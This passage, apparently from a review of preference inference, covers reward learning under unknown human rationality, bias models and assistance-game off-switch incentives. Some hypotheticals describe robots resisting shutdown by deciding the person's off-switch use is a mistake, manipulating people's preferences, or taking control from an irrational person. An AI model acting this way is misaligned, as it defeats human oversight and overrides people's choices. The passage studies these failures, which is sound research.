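| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | they want to do exactly what they do, including spilling the milk |
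| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | they hate everything they do |

A robot that believed the last of these would try to stop the person from doing anything they normally do.

The result also limits what a robot can guarantee. Let D be the largest regret (reward lost compared with the best policy) possible for any policy and any reward function, and suppose that it occurs with the reward function R. D is then the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can achieve under R. If the robot chooses a policy worth V under R:

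1. Its regret under R is the best value minus V.
2. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so its regret is V minus the worst value.
3. These two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

If the person's rationality is unknown, any behaviour the robot observes is compatible with both a reward function R and its negation −R. No policy can therefore guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. If the right drink is worth one unit more than the wrong one, a robot that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of one half, whichever drink the person prefers, and no amount of observation lets it guarantee a lower one.

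This is a worst-case result, in which the perverse tea lover counts as much as the ordinary coffee lover. Most people would say the ordinary explanation is far more likely, but it is hard to explain where that judgement comes from, since it can't come from the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A simplicity prior gives a higher probability to pairs of planner and reward function with shorter programs.

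Their proof that this doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs is short. It starts with the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with the person's behaviour. The program for that pair can be extended to compute π by applying p to R. A few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. For the habit explanation, for instance, these lines define a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, provided that the programming language can express these steps briefly.

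The same reasoning applies to the pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R). Adding two minus signs turns either pair into the other, so neither can be much more complex than the other.

Obvious repairs don't work either. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the explanation that the person acts from habit, because its reward is zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanation that the person wants to do exactly what they do, because its planner simply picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as someone who acts from habit in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what they do in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference,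 but for two of the three pairs the proof needs an extra assumption about how planners read reward functions.

None of this yet shows that a simplicity prior would choose the wrong pair. For that, the pair we would consider reasonable has to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, and this part of the argument is a conjecture. The paper gives no formal definition of "reasonable", because a definition would probably solve the problem by itself. It offers three informal arguments:

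- A reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to give the right size for each effect.
- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in an experiment on a famous decision problem, the Allais paradox, changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Any particular pair has to choose between such judgements, and behaviour doesn't determine the choice.
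- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes for a very long time, without success.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would count against using simplicity in physics. A physical theory also has two parts, the laws and the initial conditions, which together produce everything that happens. These can also form degenerate pairs, such as an initially empty universe and a single law that lists every later event. If the argument is sound, Kokotajlo said, simplicity shouldn't be enough to find the laws of physics, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

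Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict what happens, including what would happen in experiments nobody has run. The equivalent for a person is to find π, and simplicity may work well for that. Splitting π into a planner and a reward function is a further step. Physicists could finish their work with unlimited data and computing power, but someone who knew all of π would still have to decide which parts were mistakes. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post, similarly argues that the reason for ascribing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

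Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating laws from initial conditions. But Armstrong's distinction seems right in this case. Rival physical laws usually predict different results for some experiment that somebody could run, but a person and their mirror image would behave identically in every experiment.

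Kokotajlo's other objection was stronger. The three arguments for the conjecture show that a reasonable pair is complex, but they would need to show that it is more complex than the simplest way of generating the behaviour. The brain may produce behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward. If so, the shortest program for π would contain the reasonable pair, and a search for the simplest explanation would find that pair before any of the degenerate ones, which are built from π.

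Armstrong replied that a reasonable pair shows how biased each action is, while the degenerate pairs contain only trivial information about bias. A program for the reasonable pair therefore has to be long enough to produce both the behaviour and the biases. It could be about as short as a program for the behaviour alone only if there is a simple way to work out the biases from the behaviour. He accepted that such a method might exist, but took the failure to find one so far as evidence that it doesn't.

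This is a reasonable bet, but the conjecture remains open. Kokotajlo didn't expect simplicity to be enough either. He thought a better theory of the mind would probably divide it into many parts, and that people would then argue about which parts count as what the person wants.

The result about mirror images doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it is weaker than it may sound. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the mirror image is about a thousandth as probable as the ordinary coffee lover. But a programming language built around minimising instead of maximising could make the mirror image more probable. The ten-bit difference would then reflect the choice of language and contain no information about the coffee drinker.

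### Bias is a harder problem than noise

The problem is less artificial than the example of the perverse tea lover suggests, and it is more serious when two explanations of the same behaviour are both plausible. In the comments on Kokotajlo's reply, Armstrong said that a designer could exclude the three degenerate pairs with two bits of information.

*Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* (2017) gives an example based on the experiments with irrelevant numbers. Someone values a keyboard at $25, give or take some random noise. If the seller first asks for the last two digits of their social security number, s, their average valuation becomes

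¾ × $25 + ¼ × s

With digits of 10 they would pay about $21, and with digits of 90 about $41. Random noise alone can't explain this, because noise doesn't move the average. Two explanations fit the data equally well. Either the keyboard is always worth $25 to the person and hearing a number biases them, or they are unbiased and the keyboard is worth more to them after they hear a large number. They are also about equally complex explanations, since the same formula appears in the planner in one and in the reward function in the other.

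Suppose the person's digits are 90, the seller has just asked for them, and the keyboard costs $35. A robot shopping for this person should buy the keyboard under one explanation and refuse under the other.

A designer could try to separate biases from preferences by favouring simple reward functions and attributing complications in behaviour to the planner. But people have complicated tastes, in food and music for example, and this rule would treat some of them as errors. If someone pays more for the same wine in a restaurant with a pianist, they may be paying for the music, or the music may be impairing their judgement. Which explanation we choose depends on what we think they should be willing to pay for.

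Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. These assumptions may be about which reward functions are likely or what counts as approximately rational. People agree fairly often about what others want, so they must share some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than observed behaviour. This doesn't rule out inferring preferences with their help.

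### The error model is the main thing

Christiano had already reached much the same view, without a theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In this problem, a robot must find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants. The problem is "easy" because the robot has unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought researchers had made very little progress even on this version.

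If a robot only has to perform a task as well as a human expert, it can predict what the expert would do and copy it, and a more accurate model is always better. But even a perfect model of the expert would reproduce the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the robot needs a model of human error to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore calls that model "the main affair" instead of a technical detail.

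Ordinary machine learning can't supply the missing assumption about a person's rationality, because a model can predict decisions accurately without separating the person's preferences from their errors. In Milli and Dragan's small-scale example of this problem, the better predictor of behaviour was worse at inferring which drink the person preferred.

Christiano did allow that simple error models work in narrow domains where people act almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. They are much less likely to work for designing a city or running a company. This distinction seems a better guide to practice than the worst-case bound, because it shows how the danger depends on the task. The taxi drivers whose routes Ziebart and colleagues predicted were experienced and had a fairly clear goal, so assuming they usually chose well probably didn't mislead anyone.

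### What changes when the noise model is known

Cao and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the observer knows exactly how the person's choices depend on their values. Their person follows a version of the Boltzmann rule with a known temperature T. (It differs slightly from the usual one, because this person wants variety as well as reward and expects to go on choosing in the same varied way.)

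One environment still isn't enough. Let v(s) be the value of being in state s, meaning everything the person can expect from that point on. For any function v we like, there is exactly one reward function that produces both v and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, because a person may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to, and their choices reveal only the total.

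Suppose that in the kitchen T = 1 and the person chooses coffee over tea 73% of the time. Coffee is then worth one unit more than tea, but that unit may come from its taste or from feeling alert afterwards. Now suppose the coffee is decaffeinated but tastes the same, and the person knows this. If they choose it over tea only 52.5% of the time, taste accounts for 0.1 of the unit and alertness for the other 0.9.

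The main theorem generalises this. If the observer sees the person in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors, the equations above can be subtracted from each other, which removes the unknown rewards. What remains is a set of linear equations for the state values v and ṽ in the two environments. They settle the matter if the environments are "value-distinguishing", which means that

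w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The observer can then recover the reward function up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

The environments must also differ enough. If the second coffee has only 5% less caffeine and caffeine's effect is proportional to the dose, an error of 0.01 in measuring how much the person's preference changed becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimated value of feeling alert. Sometimes a deadline can replace the second environment. Someone with no time left for later benefits chooses an action for its own sake, so changes in their behaviour as the deadline approaches help separate the two motives.

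The data can also be hard to get. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the two sets of observations as coming from two experts with the same reward function. Two people rarely want exactly the same things, so a household robot would have to watch one person in different circumstances and assume that their preferences stayed the same.

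Observing the person in a second environment can also show that the human model is wrong. In one environment, some reward function always fits a person who takes every action at least occasionally. With two environments, there may be no single reward function that fits both sets of choices, in which case at least one of the observer's assumptions is false.

All of this still depends on knowing T. The same two percentages from the coffee experiment lead to different preferences if the observer assumes a different temperature:

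| Assumed temperature | Value of ordinary coffee minus tea | Value of decaffeinated coffee minus tea |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| T = 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| T = −1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The negative temperature describes the perverse person, who chooses worse options more often. Every row fits the data perfectly. Changing T from 1 to 2 only doubles the scale of the inferred preferences, which matters when the robot has to weigh the drink against something else, such as the annoyance of being asked. Changing the sign of T reverses the preferences, and so changes which drink the robot should make. Observing the person in more environments doesn't resolve either ambiguity, because the same substitution works in all of them.

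The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Cao and colleagues identify the reward function after fixing the planner, while Armstrong and Mindermann's result that it can't be identified applies when the planner is unknown.

### What this threatens in assistance games

Assistance-game theory is commonly described as having a robot that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it by watching them. This description omits that the robot can learn this only if somebody has told it how to interpret people's behaviour. The theorems about assistance games are unaffected because they specify how the person behaves.

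We might hope to avoid this by making the robot uncertain about the planner as well. But if two pairs predict the same behaviour, Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them:

P(p, R | data) / P(p′, R′ | data) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′)

Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether a person prefers coffee or tea. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the person usually choosing the drink they prefer, and 0.01 to their usually choosing the other one. As it watches the person usually choose coffee, its belief that they prefer coffee rises towards 0.99 but no further. That is good enough for most purposes, but the limit comes entirely from the designer's prior.

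The robot's incentive to let the person use the off switch depends on the same assumption. If the person is perverse with probability q, the robot's uncertainty about the action gives it less reason to wait, because the term σ²E[π′] in the formula for Δ is multiplied by 1 − 2q. This hardly matters when q = 0.01. At q = ½, the person's decision provides no information, and the robot has no positive incentive to let them decide.

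Ordinary biases are more likely to cause trouble. A person might switch the robot off whenever it picks up a knife to chop vegetables. They may not want a robot to handle knives, or they may want the vegetables chopped but panic when they see the blade. A robot whose model of the person includes panic may conclude that they are switching it off by mistake, and find a way to keep chopping. Seeing the person reach for the switch more times won't show whether the robot is right.

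Armstrong and Mindermann also worry about robots that can change people. A complete policy includes what someone would do after manipulative advertising or brain surgery. If a robot drives someone to buy coffee all day, one compatible pair describes a person rationally pursuing a new love of coffee, and another describes a person whose preferences the robot has overridden. Choosing between them also requires a normative assumption. A robot might benefit from the first interpretation, since people are easier to satisfy once they have been made to want something easy to provide.

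### Does it help to ask?

The natural solution to the knife problem is to ask the person. They might say, "I don't mind the knife, it just startles me." A commenter on Kokotajlo's reply similarly suggested that the degenerate explanations would be hard to reconcile with statements like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now".

Armstrong replied that speech is also behaviour. Christiano's table of behaviour already includes every answer to every question. The person may be reporting a real preference, or they may dislike the knife and be embarrassed to admit it. An honest coffee lover and their mirror image, who prefers tea but says the opposite, give the same answer. To use that answer as evidence, the robot must assume something about how answers relate to preferences.

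Asking is still useful, because an assumption such as "people are usually right about whether they panicked" can be much easier to state and defend than a complete account of human bias. It may be false in some cases, but it lets the robot distinguish two explanations that fit all the other evidence. Such an assumption won't be enough for every question. People's reports about their own values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, so the robot would also need to know which reports to trust.

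They suggest that how a person reaches a decision is also evidence. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls. She may want to win and have calculated from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same action. If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would also need to know what each part of the procedure represented, and with a brain that requires more assumptions.

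### Which came first?

The theorem is a serious difficulty for any theory that infers preferences from behaviour. But researchers introduced models of noisy and teaching humans before the theorem appeared, so they can't have done so to protect assistance games from it.

| Date | Work | The problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on teaching | IRL assumed that people act as if no robot were watching |
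| November 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the off switch | machines have reasons to avoid shutdown, and real people make mistakes |
| May 2017 | Milli and colleagues on obedience | a robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders |
| October 2017 | first informal posts on the impossibility argument | the planner is unknown |
| December 2017 | Armstrong and Mindermann's paper | the same, with proofs |

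A list of posts attached to *Humans have no values* dates the first informal version of the theorem, "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever", to 13 October 2017. Fisac and colleagues' model of a pedagogic human also came before the theorem.

The off-switch paper responds to work by Soares and colleagues in 2015, who had tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. At best, that made the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the machine to have a positive reason to leave the switch alone. They modelled the person as Boltzmann-rational, an assumption already familiar from IRL, because perfect rationality was so unrealistic. The obedience paper belongs to a discussion, dating back to at least 1970, about machines that act on what users mean instead of what they type.

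A weaker suspicion is harder to dismiss, because the changes of 2016 and 2017 dealt with the difficulties their authors described but not with systematic human error. Researchers already knew that people err systematically as well as randomly, and in 2015 Evans and colleagues had published methods for learning the preferences of people with particular biases. The Boltzmann rule doesn't account for systematic error, and Christiano mentions choices "randomized with a bias towards better actions" as an example of an error model that is too simple.

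If anything, the obedience paper influenced Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite it as evidence that a wrong model of someone's preferences can make a robot confidently do harm. They also extend its case for disobedience, arguing that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person altogether.

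## Can a robot learn a person's biases, and what does a wrong human model cost?

A person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. After a few such trips, a robot that allows only for random mistakes will conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. A robot that allows for temptation may conclude that they prefer the café. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't show which conclusion is right, so a robot that learns biases and preferences together needs a further assumption. Researchers have tried several, which differ in how much the designer has to know beforehand.

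### Listing the possible biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gave the robot a list of ways people go wrong. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

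This produces the detour for doughnuts if, for example, k = 1, the café is worth 10, and a doughnut is worth 5.5. The café is five minutes away, and the doughnut shop is three minutes away on the same road. At the start, the discounted value of the café is 10/6, or 1.67, and that of the doughnut is 5.5/4, or 1.38, so the person heads for the café. Two minutes later, the café's value is 10/4, or 2.5, and the doughnut's is 5.5/2, or 2.75, so the person goes into the doughnut shop.

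Evans and colleagues call this person naive for not foreseeing the change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same tastes does foresee it. If a six-minute route to the café avoids the shop, the sophisticated person takes that longer route, because the café six minutes away counts for 10/7, or 1.43, which is still more than the doughnut.

The robot in this model considers every combination of preferences, beliefs about which places are open, discounting (none, naive or sophisticated) and random noise. It starts with a prior over these combinations and updates them jointly by Bayes' rule. The extra assumption is that one of the combinations describes the real person. None describes the perverse tea lover, because the noise ranges only from random choice to perfect choice.

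In one test, the robot saw a person eat at the doughnut shop twice and take a long route to the café once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. That is too close to half to show what most people would think. The paper gives a margin of seven points, which looks like one standard error, since a 95% interval for 50 answers would be about 14 points either way. But if people assumed that others like best what they choose most often, nearly everyone would have answered "doughnuts".

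Another experiment shows how easily biases can be confused. Participants explained the walker's route without being told what the walker knew. When the walker took the long way round to the café, many thought he had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model also assigned a higher probability to false beliefs than to self-control, because self-control explains the route only if the values of the doughnut and the café fall within a narrow range.

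The walker was fictional, so there were no real preferences for the robot to infer. Agreement with human judges is evidence that the model interprets behaviour as people do, but not that people interpret it correctly. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard.

### Learning the bias from examples

A robot with an incomplete list of human biases can misread what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A robot that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

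Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the list by having a neural network learn the planner. The network receives a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its predictions match the person's behaviour. The same procedure can instead hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

Learning a person's biases requires two assumptions. The first is that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which lets the robot combine evidence from many of them. This doesn't rule out someone with the opposite rewards who always plans to minimize them, and who would behave identically. So the robot must also either know the person's rewards in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal. If it assumes the person is close to optimal, the network first learns to imitate simulated optimal people,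 and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The researchers tested both methods on randomly generated 14 × 14 mazes, using 12 kinds of simulated person. Six were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had the person's policies for 8,000 mazes. The method with known rewards also had the rewards for 7,000 of these mazes and inferred the rest. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would obtain by using the inferred rewards. It also shows how often each method predicted an optimal person's moves after the walls had changed.

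| Method | Reward, average over 12 people | Reward, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
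| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either standard model. But when the network had neither known rewards nor a near-optimal starting point, the rewards it inferred were almost useless, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem. That version best predicted an optimal person's moves, while the exact planner, which inferred the best rewards, predicted them worst. Ties between equally good moves probably explain some of the exact planner's low score. Even so, this is a more extreme case of Milli and Dragan's finding with coloured tiles that a better model of behaviour did not give better inferences.

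Shah and colleagues conclude that a robot gains much less by learning biases than it loses by planning with a neural network. They cite the gap between 98.1% for an exact planner and 86.9% for a learned one, both measured with an optimal person. The exact planner also beat both learned planners with all five people who were biased but not noisy. It was unreliable with the noisy people, and its score fell to 8.7% for two of them. In these mazes, then, ignoring noise lowered the score far more than ignoring bias did. An exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise would have been a stronger competitor, but the paper doesn't include one.

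All of these people were simulated, and a household robot is unlikely to see someone perform 7,000 tasks for which it already knows their preferences. The near-optimal starting point is more practical, but it brings back a mild version of the assumption the method was meant to replace.

### When people are still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the usual assumption that the person knows θ from the start. It uses the slot-machine game described earlier, in which the robot can learn only from the person's suggestions.

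Suppose someone tries a new kind of coffee, happens to get a bad cup, and goes back to tea. A robot that treats choices as noisy signs of a settled preference will count every later cup of tea as more evidence that the person prefers tea. But the person is choosing tea only because of one bad cup, and if the robot keeps making tea, they will never find out that they would have liked the coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with slot machines. If the person always suggests the machine that has paid best so far, and the robot always plays the one suggested most often, then in some games they can settle on the worse machine forever.

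They also show that the robot can help if the person most often suggests the machine with the best average payout so far. The robot keeps retrying every machine, less and less often, and otherwise plays the one the person has suggested most. The extra trials make the person's averages accurate, so the best machine eventually becomes the most frequent suggestion, and the share of plays on other machines falls to zero.

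In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, the researchers trained robots to assist people who learned in different ways. Each win pays 1, and the table gives the change in total payout compared with having no robot.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes a settled preference and random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
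| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each machine in proportion to its chance of being the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out to be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that people had settled preferences made the robot harmful in four of five cases. (Even the right model left the near-perfect learner slightly worse off, because training didn't find the ideal robot, which could have just followed the learner's suggestions.) But the model of learning didn't always have to be exactly right. A robot trained for people who usually choose the option with the best average so far also helped the three other kinds of imperfect learner. Robots trained for other learners often did harm when paired with a kind they weren't trained for.

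In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this problem outside the slot-machine setting. An observer watches someone learn a task and tries to infer the reward that person is learning to maximise. They assume either that the learner's average loss from early ignorance shrinks to zero or that the learner's behaviour approaches that of a Boltzmann-rational person. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that other guarantees are impossible. Both assumptions concern the learner's long-run behaviour, so the designer doesn't have to know which learning rule the person follows.

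### How a bias can reveal more than perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argue in *Human irrationality* that bias, though it can hinder inference, can also help if the robot models it correctly.

Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea by either one unit or three, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. When the beans run out, fetching more is worthwhile only if the gap is three, because the trip takes robot time worth two units to the person. An optimal person makes coffee every morning in both cases, so the robot never learns whether to go. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes coffee on 73% of mornings if the gap is one unit and on 95% if it is three. If the robot sees 19 coffees and one tea, the odds on the larger gap rise to about 27 to 1, and it should fetch the beans.

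The proof by Chan, Critch and Dragan has the same structure. One option is worth θ, one of a set of positive numbers, and the other is worth nothing. An optimal person picks the first option whatever θ is, so their choices give no information about its value. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks the second by mistake, and how often they do so is different for each value of θ.

The advantage depends on the robot knowing β. If the robot considers β = 3 as likely as β = 1, the 19 coffees might come from a reliable person with a weak preference for coffee, and watching for longer won't rule this out. The person is also worse off for providing the extra information, since they sometimes get the drink they like less.

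Short-sightedness can help in a similar way. In one of the paper's grid examples, a large reward lies beyond a hole and a smaller one is nearby. A far-sighted person goes round the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth anything, and so reveals its value.

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested the idea on 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the robot the exact model of each simulated person's bias. They varied the strength of eight biases, including optimism, the illusion of control and several kinds of short-sightedness, and compared the most informative strength of each with optimal behaviour. With the longest demonstrations, seven of the eight led to better inferences than optimal behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains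 and losses. Many other strengths made inference worse.

They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver had to merge between two cars and the robot had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Each put a different weight on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the robot gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. With drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the probability was about 50%, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

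Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The study did not test real people, so we don't yet know whether they could do this consistently enough for it to be useful. A robot can also get varied behaviour by changing the person's surroundings, without asking them to behave badly. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the robot decide which doors of a maze to open before the person walks through it. By choosing layouts that would help it distinguish between the remaining possible rewards, the robot learned the rewards more accurately than a passive observer did. The person in this work is optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and the robot knows which.

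The same 2021 simulations give a first estimate of how much a wrong human model harms the robot's inferences. When the person had a systematic bias and the robot assumed Boltzmann noise, the robot's conclusions after watching the person could be worse than its prior. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was usually much better than assuming Boltzmann noise, and so was mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

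### Which mistakes are harmless?

Simulations can cover only the biases that someone thought to include. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask which differences between the real person and the robot's model would be harmless given unlimited data.

Let g be the way a person turns rewards into behaviour, and let f be the robot's model of g. If the person's true reward function is R, the robot sees the behaviour g(R) and infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R′ is good enough. The weaker standard requires R′ and R to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable.

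| The robot assumes that the person is | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | none | none, and it can fail even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | any pattern of mistakes, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only a wrong β |
| seeking variety as well as reward (maximum causal entropy) | some, but they are hard to describe simply | only a wrong weight on variety |

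The entry for the Boltzmann model under the weaker standard follows from how a Boltzmann robot learns: it concludes that the person's most frequent action in each state is the best one. The robot therefore gets the optimal policies right if and only if that is true in every state. How the person's mistakes are otherwise distributed doesn't matter.

Suppose someone likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and chooses coffee on 90% of mornings. On the other mornings they are half asleep and usually pick up the water glass because it is nearest. They end up having water 8% of the time and tea 2%. The robot correctly learns to make coffee, but it also infers that the person prefers water to tea, and it will serve water when the coffee runs out.

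The person who gives in to doughnuts fails even the weaker standard, because at the door of the shop they most often go in, although they would be better off walking on. This gives a precise meaning to the earlier point that bias is worse than noise. The Boltzmann model can tolerate any errors that leave the best action the most common one, and Skalse and Abate prove that it can't tolerate any others.

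Their most surprising result is about the discount factor γ, which designers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. If the robot's γ is wrong at all, none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies, except in environments where the person's actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true if the robot is wrong about how actions affect the world.

The reason is that bonuses of the form 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cancel out for a robot that assumes γ = 0.9. Adding them to a reward function changes nothing the robot can observe, so it has no evidence against any choice of Φ. But if the true discount factor is 0.99, the bonuses don't cancel, and apart from a constant, they amount to a penalty of 0.09Φ(s′) for every state s′ the person enters. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, these penalties can outweigh the person's real preferences.

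The guarantee fails, but a particular robot may still do well. One that prefers simple reward functions has no reason to pick an enormous Φ. Skalse and Abate also note that some counterexamples disappear if the designer knows enough about the form of the reward, for example that only one event is rewarded.

### How large can the damage be?

The 2022 theorems treat every error alike, so a robot that slightly misjudges one rare situation fails just as a robot that learns the opposite of the person's preferences does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the two standards with a distance between reward functions. They remove any part of each function that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescale what is left to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. Two functions that rank all policies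 alike are at distance 0, and a function and its negative are at distance 1. A human model is ε-robust to a given kind of person if the reward function the robot infers is never more than ε from the person's true one.

Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for this, and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. In the three-drinks example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person has coffee on 98% of mornings, tea on 1.9% and water on 0.1%. The real person has the same preferences, but has water on 1.9% of mornings and tea on 0.1% because the water glass is nearer. The two people differ on fewer than two mornings in a hundred, yet the robot's inferred reward function is at a distance of 0.43 from the true one. A Boltzmann robot infers values from the ratios between probabilities, and when two actions are both rare, a tiny change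 in behaviour can reverse their ratio.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a bad worst case. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and real probabilities agree. They prove that when actions vary continuously, a model can be as accurate as we like by this measure and still lead the robot to preferences that are wrong by half the width of the whole range. (The paper's bound, which is for the squared error, is twice what its argument supports. An estimate in the middle of the range can't be wrong by that much.)

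The proof constructs a person who behaves as the model predicts, except for an extreme liking for actions within tiny intervals around those the robot happened to observe. For example, someone who dislikes milk might have an overwhelming urge to pour exactly 212.6 millilitres of it. If the robot sees them do this once, it infers that they love milk. The intervals can be so narrow that the urge hardly affects the person's overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a person unlikely.

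Their milder bound needs a condition called strong log-concavity. For each action, the logarithm of its probability must have a single peak as θ varies and must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. If θ* is the true preference and θ̃ the robot's estimate, then

average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the real person and the model

so halving the error in the human model halves the bound. With unlimited data there is a short proof:

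1. The robot picks the θ̃ that brings its model as close as possible to the real behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence.
2. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* increases the divergence by at least (c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)².
3. The increase can't be greater than the whole divergence at θ*. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

The paper assumes log-concavity for both the person and the robot's model of the person, but this argument needs it only for the robot's model, where a designer can check it. Log-concavity can fail when the task involves planning. On one small grid in the paper, going up is the best move when θ is low or high but not in between, so the probability of that move has two peaks as a function of θ.

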